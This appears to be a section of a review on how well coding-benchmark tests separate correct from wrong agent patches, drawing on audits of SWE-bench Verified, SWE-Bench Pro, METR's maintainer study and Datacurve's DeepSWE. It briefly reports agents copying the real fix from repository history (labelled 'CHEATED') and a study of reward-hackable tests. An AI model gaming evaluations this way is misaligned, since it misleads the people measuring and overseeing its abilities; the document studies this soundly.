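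Both tasks passed the 2024 screening, so under its rules all three annotators must have rated each task's tests 0 or 1. They did so although the instructions list tests that rely on a new function as one of the most common problems. Careful people evidently miss such flaws even when told what to look for.

### The replacement had the same problem

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. SWE-Bench Pro's task descriptions also list requirements and the names that the tests rely on, which should prevent failures like the one in pylint. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later.

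OpenAI had by then audited the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These tasks then went through two reviews. In one, investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran tests and read nearby code in each repository to see whether a programmer could have inferred the missing details, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers assessed each task, forming an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

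The audit sorts the flaws into four main groups. Overly strict tests are what February's audit called narrow tests. Underspecified prompts were previously called wide tests, and the new name places the fault in the description instead of the test. Changing either the description or the test can repair such a task. The `nthroot_mod` task, for example, would become fair if the agent saw all three issues or if someone deleted the extra tests. A misleading prompt points the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, whose description asks for one space where the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

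The fourth group, *low-coverage tests*, is the source of false positives, because these tests check too little of the requested feature and can pass an incomplete fix. Low coverage was the most common issue in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks (about 30) according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% (about 69) according to the engineers. Most of the faults that OpenAI found therefore make tests unfair to correct work. Still, the number of tasks in which the engineers found low coverage to be the most common issue was more than a quarter of the number they judged broken.

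### What an audit of failures can find

OpenAI chose the tasks for its February audit because o3 kept failing them. If a test accepted every patch that made an error message disappear, right or wrong, o3 would pass it in all 64 runs, and the task would never reach the engineers. The audit was therefore likely to find false negatives and unlikely to find false positives. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about the failures, which is that we can learn from a sample chosen this way how tests go wrong, but not how often they go wrong across the benchmark. If none of the other 362 tasks had a flaw, the 82 flawed tasks would be 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, far below the 59.4% that people usually quote.

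The July audit was broader. Its filter also covered successful attempts in principle, and its categories included tests that are too lenient. But the filter relied partly on traces of failed runs, which a lenient test does not produce, and the engineers reviewed only the tasks it flagged, not the other 445. The engineers also named low coverage more than twice as often as the agents did, which suggests that this flaw is easy to overlook. For these reasons, the 9.4% may well be too low. It also counts tasks, and a task with a lenient test causes a false positive only when an agent submits a wrong patch that passes the test.

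The number of unfair tests an audit finds depends on how much the auditors expect a programmer to infer. Brand and Denain (2025) of the research group Epoch AI, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined 40 of the 85 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. They deliberately judged the tasks strictly to get an upper limit. One issue described a problem with negative hours, and they counted the task as invalid because the tests also tried negative minutes. Many programmers would say that a proper fix should cover minutes too, in which case a patch that handles only hours should fail.

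Nobody outside OpenAI can see how its engineers decided cases like this. The company published all its 2024 annotations, but Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that it released no labels for individual tasks from either 2026 audit. The pylint and SymPy examples are convincing, but outsiders can't tell how many of the other 80 tasks are as clear.

### Looking at every task instead

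Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, avoided this selection problem by examining whole benchmarks. They gave two language models from different companies each task's description and tests, but not the repository or the reference patch. Each model had to imagine competent developers writing correct fixes from the description alone, and judge whether all of those fixes would pass the tests. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models judged that some would fail.

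Aggarwal and Hu first tried the method on 206 tasks with known answers. It flagged 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found too strict and 4% of those that reviewers and agents had treated as fine. On the full benchmarks, it flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The 206 tasks were clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline ones.

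In one flagged task, a Django form field for dates crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", but the issue does not specify what to return, and the field already returns other invalid dates as entered. A fix that did the same for enormous years would stop the crash but fail the test.

The top 30 agents on the leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks made up less than a quarter of the benchmark but accounted for nearly two thirds of these agents' failures. Flagged tasks also tend to be harder, but the gap in solve rates exceeded 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

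A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong. To check for this, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged tests wherever they went beyond the description. Each loosened suite still had to reject the unrepaired program and accept both the reference patch and the patches that had passed before. They then retested 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests, and 1,331 (61%) passed.

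Some of these patches are probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches pass. As a comparison, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen one requirement in tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of those came from five tasks. The researchers read some of the patches and found that in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. Among the flagged tasks, one loosened pylint test accepts any absolute path that names pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to allow.

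Aggarwal and Hu treat their result as an upper limit on how much correct work strict tests reject. If all 1,331 patches are correct, the median agent should gain 45 tasks. An average agent in this group fails roughly 127, so unfair details in the tests would explain about a third of its failures. The true share could be somewhat higher because the count leaves out tasks that only one judge flagged. Still, these figures better support the claim that tests often reject correct work than the claim that most failures are unfair.

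How often tests fail correct work also depends on how the benchmark was built. Ding studied SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of sequential tasks. In 25 of its 98 scored tasks, a test depends on a name or file path that the description does not state and that an agent could not infer. Parts of the software with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts without one. When Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, that part's tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases. Across four other benchmarks, at least a third of the tasks had such gaps when their descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

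### Passing an unfair test from memory

An unfair test doesn't always produce a failure. During its February audit, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model described such a parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django 4.1 did introduce it, and the model had apparently learned about it from the release notes in its training data.

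OpenAI then looked for memorised solutions more systematically. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, it gave GPT-5 the description, reference patch and tests, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns about what they could recall. A further model judged how much task-specific information they revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce details of at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the changed lines of the reference patch. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training, but it published no figure for how many passes depend on memorisation.

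A patch recalled from memory, like a copied one, can still be correct. But comparing its result with another agent's no longer shows only how well each solved the problem, because the other agent may solve it just as well, use a different name and fail. Ding found that hidden names favour agents that reproduce those of the original project, although removing the affected tests left the overall ranking largely unchanged. A passing result also can't show whether the agent remembered the name, guessed it or worked it out from the surrounding code.

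Top scores now exceed the share of tasks in which the audits found no flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Even if the model passed all 418 tasks in which OpenAI's audit had found no flaw, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed ones. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had already reached 80.3% when OpenAI declared about 30% of the benchmark broken. By the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, the best model must have passed at least 105 of them, and low-coverage tests can explain at most 69 of those passes.

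Agents can evidently pass many tasks that have unfair tests. One explanation is memorisation. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both added footnotes to their own scores acknowledging signs of it. Anthropic nevertheless argues that memorisation does not explain Mythos Preview's improvement. If that is right, a capable agent can infer more from a repository than OpenAI's engineers thought possible, and some of the tests they judged unfair were only difficult.

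Memorised fixes and weak tests are separate problems. Wu and colleagues observe that a new task can have weak tests, and that tests can be strong even when the task's solution appeared in the training data. New tasks make it harder for an agent to pass from memory, but a wrong patch will pass a weak test just as easily.

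## The case that passing tests is too low a standard

Even if every test suite passed all the correct patches and failed all the wrong ones, some researchers would still object to the scores. They want to know whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch, which no test suite can measure. Tests check only what a program does, but maintainers also have to read the code and change it later.

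*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ program. The agent must write a function called `LOG_WARNING`, which prints to the channel for error messages, and use it wherever the program prints a warning. Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainers want the whole message to go through the function. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, sends only the first line through `LOG_WARNING` and writes the rest directly to the error channel. The program behaves the same either way, printing the same text in the same place. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of the warning will go to the file. Under the task's rules, this is a reason to reject the patch.

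A patch can be correct but not *mergeable* (acceptable to the maintainers as it stands). Wu and colleagues complain that labels such as "correct" and "resolved" don't distinguish between a patch that passed some tests, one that matched a reference on some inputs, and one that a person judged to meet the requirements.

### Asking the maintainers

METR put the question to maintainers in a March 2026 study. It recruited four by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and agents pass the tests on those 95 about as often as on the full set.

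The patches came from earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR uploaded them to private copies of the repositories, restored to their state at the time of each issue. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they would any other contribution, and METR did not tell them who had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They also reviewed 47 of the human reference patches in the same way.

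Of the 296 AI-written patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the main results are based on these. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on the 31 patches that had failed and found valid work on only 1 of 27 issues.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model scores 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its patches. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

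On average, the merge rate is 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and produced a mergeable patch on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers thus accepted about four in ten of the passing patches. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after allowing for noise, though the adjusted averages put the rejected share nearer to four in ten.

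The adjustment assumes that maintainers would also reject an equally good AI-written patch about a third of the time. That is plausible, because they rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable, which means many of the rejected ones needed only small changes. But the 68% acceptance rate for human patches comes from only 47 patches. With an ordinary margin of error, that rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

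The gap remains even when small faults are forgiven. When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the models' scores were still only about half as high as their test scores. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had also found a gap, but it covered 18 much larger tasks and one model, and METR did the reviewing itself.

### Is the gap growing?

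Test scores rose faster from model to model than merge rates did, which would mean tests increasingly overstate progress. METR calls this weak evidence, and its breakdown of the results shows why. The standard error in the last column indicates how much the yearly change could easily vary by chance.

| Patches included | Adjusted gap (points) | Change in gap per year | Standard error of the change |
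|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 | +9.6 | 5.5 |
| All except GPT-5's | 20.6 | +4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | +21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 43.1 | +23.7 | 10.5 |

The gap appears in every row, but it did not grow in all of them, and in scikit-learn it shrank. The overall trend is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and most of it disappears without GPT-5, which METR leaves out when it considers only models that were the best available at their release. With five models, a single unusual one can change the slope a great deal.

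METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are less stable than the merge rates because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are similar in length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them.

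### Which rejections are false positives

Maintainers who rejected a patch could choose among three main reasons. "Core functionality" means that the patch does not resolve the issue or has bugs, and "breaks other code" means that it damages something else. A passing patch with either fault is a false positive in the strict sense. "Code quality" covers wordy code and code that ignores the project's standards. A patch with only this fault is correct, so its pass is not a false positive in that sense. METR put rejections without a recorded reason in a fourth group, which could contain false positives, correct patches or both.

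METR's text describes how the mix of these groups changed but does not give percentages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to work properly. Claude Opus 4 produced hardly any more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

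The maintainers rejected about six in ten passing patches, so the share that were wrong could be as high as that but is probably much lower. If it matched the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated or the one in five that Yu and colleagues found, wrong patches would account for between a fifth and a third of the rejections. This range is rough because those estimates come from other agents and include other projects. Still, quoting METR's gap as the rate at which tests pass wrong work would be a mistake. METR's appendix invites it by using "false positive rate" for the share of passing patches that maintainers merge.

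Reviewers can also look only for wrong patches. In *SecProbe* (2026), two automatic judges rated an agent's patch for each of 353 security tasks on a scale of 0 to 100, and a security expert examined the 41 patches on which they differed by more than 20 points. The expert found 29 of the 41 incomplete, including 8 of the 100 patches that had passed the tests. Those 8 are false positives in the strict sense. The true number may be higher, because the expert did not examine patches on which the judges' scores were closer.

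### What the agents and reviewers lacked

METR does not claim that its results show a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch and resubmit it. Acceptance is much higher when developers use agents in their own work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that real projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests made with agents, and that most rejections were due to the project's circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change. However, a developer had presumably judged each of these pull requests worth submitting, and nobody screened METR's patches in this way.

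The maintainers also reviewed the patches under artificial conditions. Projects usually run tests and style checks automatically on every proposed change, a practice called continuous integration, but METR could not do this with old versions of the code. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed some tests, but they had to judge them by reading, so some of their verdicts on functionality may be wrong. METR also gave the agents an advantage by deleting leftover debugging files from their patches and telling the maintainers not to insist on new tests.

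METR also concedes that maintainers may have guessed where a patch came from, either by remembering a human patch that their project had merged or by noticing habits typical of AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) includes a survey which suggests that this could matter. It asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed continuous integration. For changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing if AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. Recognising human patches would probably also have raised the 68% baseline, and both effects would make the agents look worse. But the maintainers rejected a third of the human patches, so they can't have been accepting everything they remembered.

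### Whether better instructions would help

METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the complaints about quality. An agent may ignore a project's conventions because its prompt doesn't mention them. Studies of prompting give this only modest support. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 113 such studies, finds that stating quality requirements in the prompt helps less than expected. In one of these studies, telling the model to act as a programmer who follows best practices for maintainability led to simpler code with fewer style warnings, but the code was correct slightly less often.

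*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents on longer work, in which they repeatedly extend their own code as requirements change. Prompts about quality made the first version less wordy, but the code then deteriorated as fast as it did without them. The prompts also raised the cost of each step by 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points. Neither work settles METR's question, because automated measurements of wordiness or complexity are a poor substitute for a maintainer's verdict, and general advice about quality is less useful than a reviewer's comments on a particular patch.

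### Benchmarks that score mergeability

The `LOG_WARNING` task belongs to FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria, some of which are *blockers*, meaning criteria a patch must meet before they would merge it. Tests and other programs check what they can, and a language model judges matters such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch receives a weighted share of the points.

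When Lu and colleagues introduced the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A harder version followed in October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 leads on it with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Both had scored above 53% on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1. Kimi K3, which had been only about ten points behind them, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

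These scores don't separate poor design from broken behaviour, since a blocker may concern either. A score of 45% also doesn't mean that 45% of the patches are mergeable, because a mergeable patch can still lose points for style. Outsiders can't easily check the results. Cognition, which sells a competing agent, planned to keep the original tasks private, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard.

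The new version also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. If a user reports a bug and similar code elsewhere has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Whether a patch that fixes only the reported bug is wrong depends on how much the request implies, as with ambiguous issues.

### Merged code can also be wrong

Maintainers can accept a patch that does not work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of 30 merged changes, 9 produced no significant speedup or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they gave the maintainers no evidence of an improvement.

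Human contributors also get faulty code through review. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to how pytest recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's installed packages. The maintainers merged code that looked for a standard marker file, but conda, a popular package manager, did not create that file. Conda users then found pytest collecting test files from their installed packages. A second change fixed the fault 25 days after the first.

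Patel and colleagues collected 212 such pairs, with a median of 88 days between the faulty change and the repair. They gave agents the original task, then ran both the task's own tests and the tests that came with the later repair. On average, eleven models passed the task's own tests on 60.7% of tasks but passed both sets on only 14.8%. When the researchers described the defect to the models, the average success rate was 91.2%, so the models could usually write the fix but had not detected the need for it. Asking Claude Opus 5 to look ahead raised its success on both sets by 11 percentage points, though prompts like this often made models worse at the original task. These rates don't carry over to ordinary tasks, because every task in the collection is one where a human programmer made a mistake that reviewers missed.

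## Which error is more common in code checks

Differences in how researchers pick cases explain much of the apparent disagreement over which error is more common. METR found valid work among the failures on only 1 of 27 issues, whereas OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks, and nearly all of those flaws were tests that reject valid work. Both studied SWE-bench Verified, and their findings can both be correct. On a common scale, the two errors look about equally frequent on SWE-bench Verified, while false negatives seem more frequent on SWE-Bench Pro. No study has measured both errors well enough to be sure which is more common.

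### One set of attempts, many percentages

Imagine 100 tasks with ten attempts at each, and an expert who knows which of the 1,000 attempts are correct:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check passes it** | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| **Check fails it** | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| **Total** | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

Wrong passes outnumber unfair failures by more than two to one. A researcher could still truthfully report any of these figures:

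| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passes among all attempts | 90 / 1,000 | 9% |
| Wrong passes among all passes | 90 / 600 | 15% |
| Wrong passes among all wrong attempts | 90 / 450 | 20% |
| Passes that maintainers would not merge, if they merge four in ten | 360 / 600 | 60% |
| Unfair failures among all attempts | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| Unfair failures among all correct attempts | 40 / 550 | 7% |
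| Unfair failures among all failures | 40 / 400 | 10% |

Any of the first four numbers could appear in a headline as the "false positive" figure, but only the 20% is strictly a false positive rate.

Suppose someone repeats METR's test on this set by asking maintainers which of the 400 failing patches they would merge. Only 40 are correct. If the maintainers merge four in ten of those 40, roughly the share of passing patches they accepted in METR's study, they will merge 16 of the 400, or 1 in 25.

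Another study counts flawed tasks, as OpenAI did. Suppose the agents always pass 50 of the tasks, so all 400 failures are on the other 50. Engineers read the tests for those 50 and find that in 30 of them a correct solution could fail. They accurately report that 60% of the tasks they examined are flawed, but most attempts at those 30 tasks may have been wrong and would have failed a fair test too. Neither study would reveal the 90 wrong passes.

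The real studies differ in the same ways. METR's maintainers judged 31 failed patches by a strict standard. One case in 27 is consistent with a true rate between almost zero and 19%. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's screening of the benchmark, although OpenAI had reported two weeks earlier that the screening missed many unfair tests. METR's results were similar when it corrected its scores using the rate of 1 in 27, but a higher rate would further narrow the gap between test scores and merge rates.

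### Datacurve's audit of both errors

Comparing the two errors directly requires looking for both in the same attempts. Datacurve, a startup, did this in May 2026 when it released DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks from 91 repositories. (Together AI's coding agent of the same name is unrelated.) VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from DeepSWE and 30 from SWE-Bench Pro, and ran ten agent configurations three times on each task, which makes about 900 attempts per benchmark. Datacurve did not select attempts by whether they had passed. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem.

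| Benchmark | Wrong work that passed | Correct work that failed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24.0% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

VentureBeat reports that SWE-Bench Pro's checks accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Both figures must be shares of all attempts reviewed, because they add up to 32.5% and the article puts incorrect verdicts at 32% of all attempts. If they were separate error rates for wrong and correct patches, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%. Out of 900 attempts, the two shares come to about 77 wrong passes and 216 unfair failures.

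The strict error rates are much higher. If half of the attempts passed, then 17% of the passes were wrong, a quarter of the wrong patches passed, and more than a third of the correct patches failed. The actual pass rate may have been different, but at any rate between 40% and 65%, between 13% and 21% of the passes would be wrong. On this measure, Datacurve's result is close to the one in five that Yu and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, although 8.5% looks much smaller.

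The figure for unfair failures is also consistent with OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Each task had 30 attempts, so the 216 unfair failures must come from at least 8 of the 30 tasks, or 27%. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. With only 30 tasks in the sample, a single task can move either error figure by more than three percentage points.

### How far to trust the judge

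Datacurve's percentages measure how often the check and a language model disagreed, and either could be wrong. Shi, a Datacurve engineer, says in the talk *DeepSWE* (2026) that human experts also took part in the review, but VentureBeat attributes the verdicts to the language model alone. According to the written version of the talk, Datacurve's later technical report describes the result as disagreement between the check and the judge, which is not the same as a true error rate.

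A model that judges patches by reading them can easily overrate them. Faros' *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* describes 152 patches that failed SWE-Bench Pro's tests even though a model judge had scored them above the average passing patch. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, had a language model examine each case. Only 23% were valid solutions with a different design from the official fix, while 47% were near misses that had the right idea but an incidental fault, such as a broken import.

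If Datacurve's judge were as lenient as Faros', its figure for unfair failures would fall from 24.0% to about 5.5%, below the 8.5% for wrong passes. There are two reasons to doubt that it was that lenient. First, Faros' judge gives partial credit by design, while Datacurve's had to decide whether the patch solved the problem. Second, on DeepSWE, where most of the models fail most of the tasks, Datacurve's judge classed only 1.1% of attempts as correct work that had failed. A judge that accepted nearly correct patches should have put many more attempts in that group, unless it could see the test results and tended to follow them.

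The count of 77 wrong passes may include correct fixes that were copied. SWE-Bench Pro's task environments contained the repository's full history, including the real fix. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each copied that fix in more than 12% of the attempts reviewed, or at least about 22 attempts. Datacurve labelled these attempts "CHEATED". If it also counted them as wrong passes, they would make up more than a quarter of the 77.

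The two sources differ even on what the copying percentages measure. VentureBeat reports that copying accounted for 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Shi gives the same percentages for how often the models tried to recover the fix.

### Datacurve's interest and an outside check

Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault with SWE-Bench Pro, because it sells training data for coding models and the comparison promotes its own benchmark over a rival's. But it published its tasks, the agents' attempts and the scoring software, so outsiders can check much of the work.

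Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran all 113 of the benchmark's reference solutions through their own checks. All of them failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a software plugin. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, even when rerun alone. Kim does not claim to know whether the cause is a broken task, an unstable test or a change in the software environment since Datacurve built it.

A random sample of 30 tasks would contain about one of these four. If ten of the 30 attempts at that task were correct and failed unfairly, they would account for the entire 1.1%. DeepSWE's false negative rate is therefore uncertain, but probably still far lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. One likely reason is that Datacurve's contributors wrote tests for the software's visible behavior, whereas SWE-Bench Pro takes its tests from merged changes, and those tests sometimes require a private function from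 the original solution. The two benchmarks also differ in program size, language and prompt, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the way the tests were written.

### The estimates side by side

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, seems to contradict Datacurve. It describes an audit of a different random sample of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, in which the most common fault was lenient tests. For one task, from the forum software NodeBB, the original developers had adjusted existing tests to fit a changed function but added no new ones. In another, from the program flipt, the operator `IsNotOneOf` wrongly behaved like `IsOneOf`, and the tests require this mistake, so they pass wrong code and also fail correct code.

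The post counts tests that could pass wrong work, whereas Datacurve counted how often wrong work actually passed. A lenient test causes no error when the agent's patch is correct, but an overly strict test fails every correct patch that lacks the required detail. Lenient tests can therefore be more common than strict ones even if unfair failures outnumber false passes, especially among capable agents.

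In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) deliberately built wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and confirmed each by running it. This shows how many tasks are vulnerable, but not how often agents produce such patches by accident. Across 134 submissions to the leaderboard, the pass rate on the vulnerable tasks was 14 points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Wrong passes may explain part of that difference, but weak tests also reject fewer correct patches.

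These are the main estimates, with the share of passing or failing work kept apart from the share of tasks:

| Study | Sample | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Passing patches, SWE-bench Verified | Developers' tests, generated tests and the researchers | About 11% of passing patches wrong |
| Yu and colleagues | Passing patches, SWE-bench Verified | Strengthened tests | 19.8% of passing patches rejected |
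| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | Passing patches, SWE-Gym | Two language models and an executed counterexample | 26.1% of distinct passing patches wrong |
| METR | Passing patches, SWE-bench Verified | Maintainers | About 60% of passing patches not mergeable |
| Rajan | 49 tasks, SWE-bench Verified | An executed wrong patch | 28.5% of tasks can pass a wrong patch |
| METR | Failed patches, SWE-bench Verified | Maintainers | Valid work on 1 of 27 issues |
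| Aggarwal and Hu | Failed patches on tasks with strict tests, SWE-bench Verified | Tests that a language model had loosened | 61% of these failed patches then passed |
| Faros | Failed patches that a model had scored highly, SWE-Bench Pro | Language model | 23% of these failed patches valid, with a different design |
| OpenAI, February | Tasks that o3 kept failing, SWE-bench Verified | Engineers | 59.4% of these tasks flawed |
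| OpenAI, July | Tasks that a filter had flagged, SWE-Bench Pro | Agents with a researcher, or engineers | 27.4% or 34.1% of all tasks broken |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 2,001 tasks, SWE-Gym | Language models and an executed alternative fix | 55% of tasks reject correct work |
| Datacurve, as reported by VentureBeat | All attempts at 30 random tasks, SWE-Bench Pro | Language model | 8.5% of attempts wrong passes, 24.0% unfair failures |

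Most of the rows can't be compared directly, but two of the studies of SWE-bench Verified cover similar groups of leading agents. Yu and colleagues' tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents, an average of 73 of the 500 tasks per agent, so wrong passes would make up 14.6% of attempts. Aggarwal and Hu put the upper limit for the median number of unfair failures among 30 agents at 45 tasks, or 9% of attempts.

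The evidence that false positives are more common is weaker than it looks. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 of Yu and colleagues' rejections and found 8 to be mistaken, which would lower Yu and colleagues' figure from 14.6% to about 12.6%. Excluding cases where the issue may not require the tested behaviour would leave only about 5%. These estimates extrapolate from one project, Django, so they are rough at best.

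The numbers of false positives and false negatives both depend on how much an agent should infer from an issue. If it is expected to infer more, some unfair failures become fair and some correct passes become false positives. On SWE-bench Verified, this choice can change which error is more common.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the evidence points more clearly to false negatives as the more common error. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the strongest systems pass more than 99% of the tasks after repairs, compared with a best score of 80.3% on the original benchmark in July. Newer models and the choice of which tasks to keep may account for part of the rise. Examining agents' failures also exposed 39 flawed tasks that an inspection of the task materials had missed, because some flaws appear only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. However, a near-perfect score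 doesn't show how many of the passes are wrong, so the repaired benchmark provides little evidence about false positives.

### Why a review declined to average the figures

Wu and colleagues reviewed 39 sources on patch correctness in November 2026, 33 of which supplied primary evidence. They chose not to combine them into one overall rate of wrong patches, and they conclude that each rate is specific to the patches and the procedure used to measure it.

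Two studies evaluated programs that generate tests to expose wrong patches. In one, two such programs together caught 51 of 189 patches, or 27%. In the other, a combination of generators caught 274 of 381, or 72%. These rates aren't comparable, because all 381 patches had been labelled wrong beforehand, whereas the 189 included correct patches that no fair test should catch. Another program caught 143 of the same 381 patches, but the programs had different time limits and handled crashes differently, so even that comparison can't show which method of generating tests is better.

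Error rates also change with the kind of patch. PATCH-SIM, a filter that compares how a program runs before and after a repair, kept all 29 correct patches in one machine-generated sample. But it rejected 16 of 194 correct patches written by human developers and, in a later study, 3 of 10 correct patches.

Several studies also reuse the same tasks or labels, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the counts at every stage of selection, report separate figures for wrong patches caught and correct patches retained, and keep undecided cases as a separate group. In their own review, they did not rerun any of the systems or measure how consistently different readers would classify the sources. Their caution against pooling is still sound because the studies use different denominators.

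### An audit that could settle it

A better audit would start with every attempt by several agents on one benchmark, and draw random samples from the passes and from the failures. It should spread both samples over as many tasks as possible, because repeated attempts at one task often run into the same flaw. Reviewers would first judge each patch without knowing the check's verdict. Each suspected error would then need evidence from running the code:

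1. For a pass, reviewers look for an input on which the patch gives a wrong result, where the issue or the project's documentation settles what the right result is.
2. For a failure, they identify the test that failed and decide whether an agent could have known what it requires. If not, they remove that requirement, run the other tests, and search for wrong results as they did for the passes.
3. They keep a case as undecided if the documents do not settle it, and report the totals with all such cases counted first as correct and then as wrong.

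The researchers would then weight the two samples by the total number of passes and failures. For example, if agents pass 74% of attempts and 20% of the sampled passes are wrong, wrong passes make up about 15% of all attempts. With 400 sampled passes and 400 sampled failures, the margin of error would be roughly three percentage points for wrong passes and just over one for unfair failures, provided that few attempts share a task.

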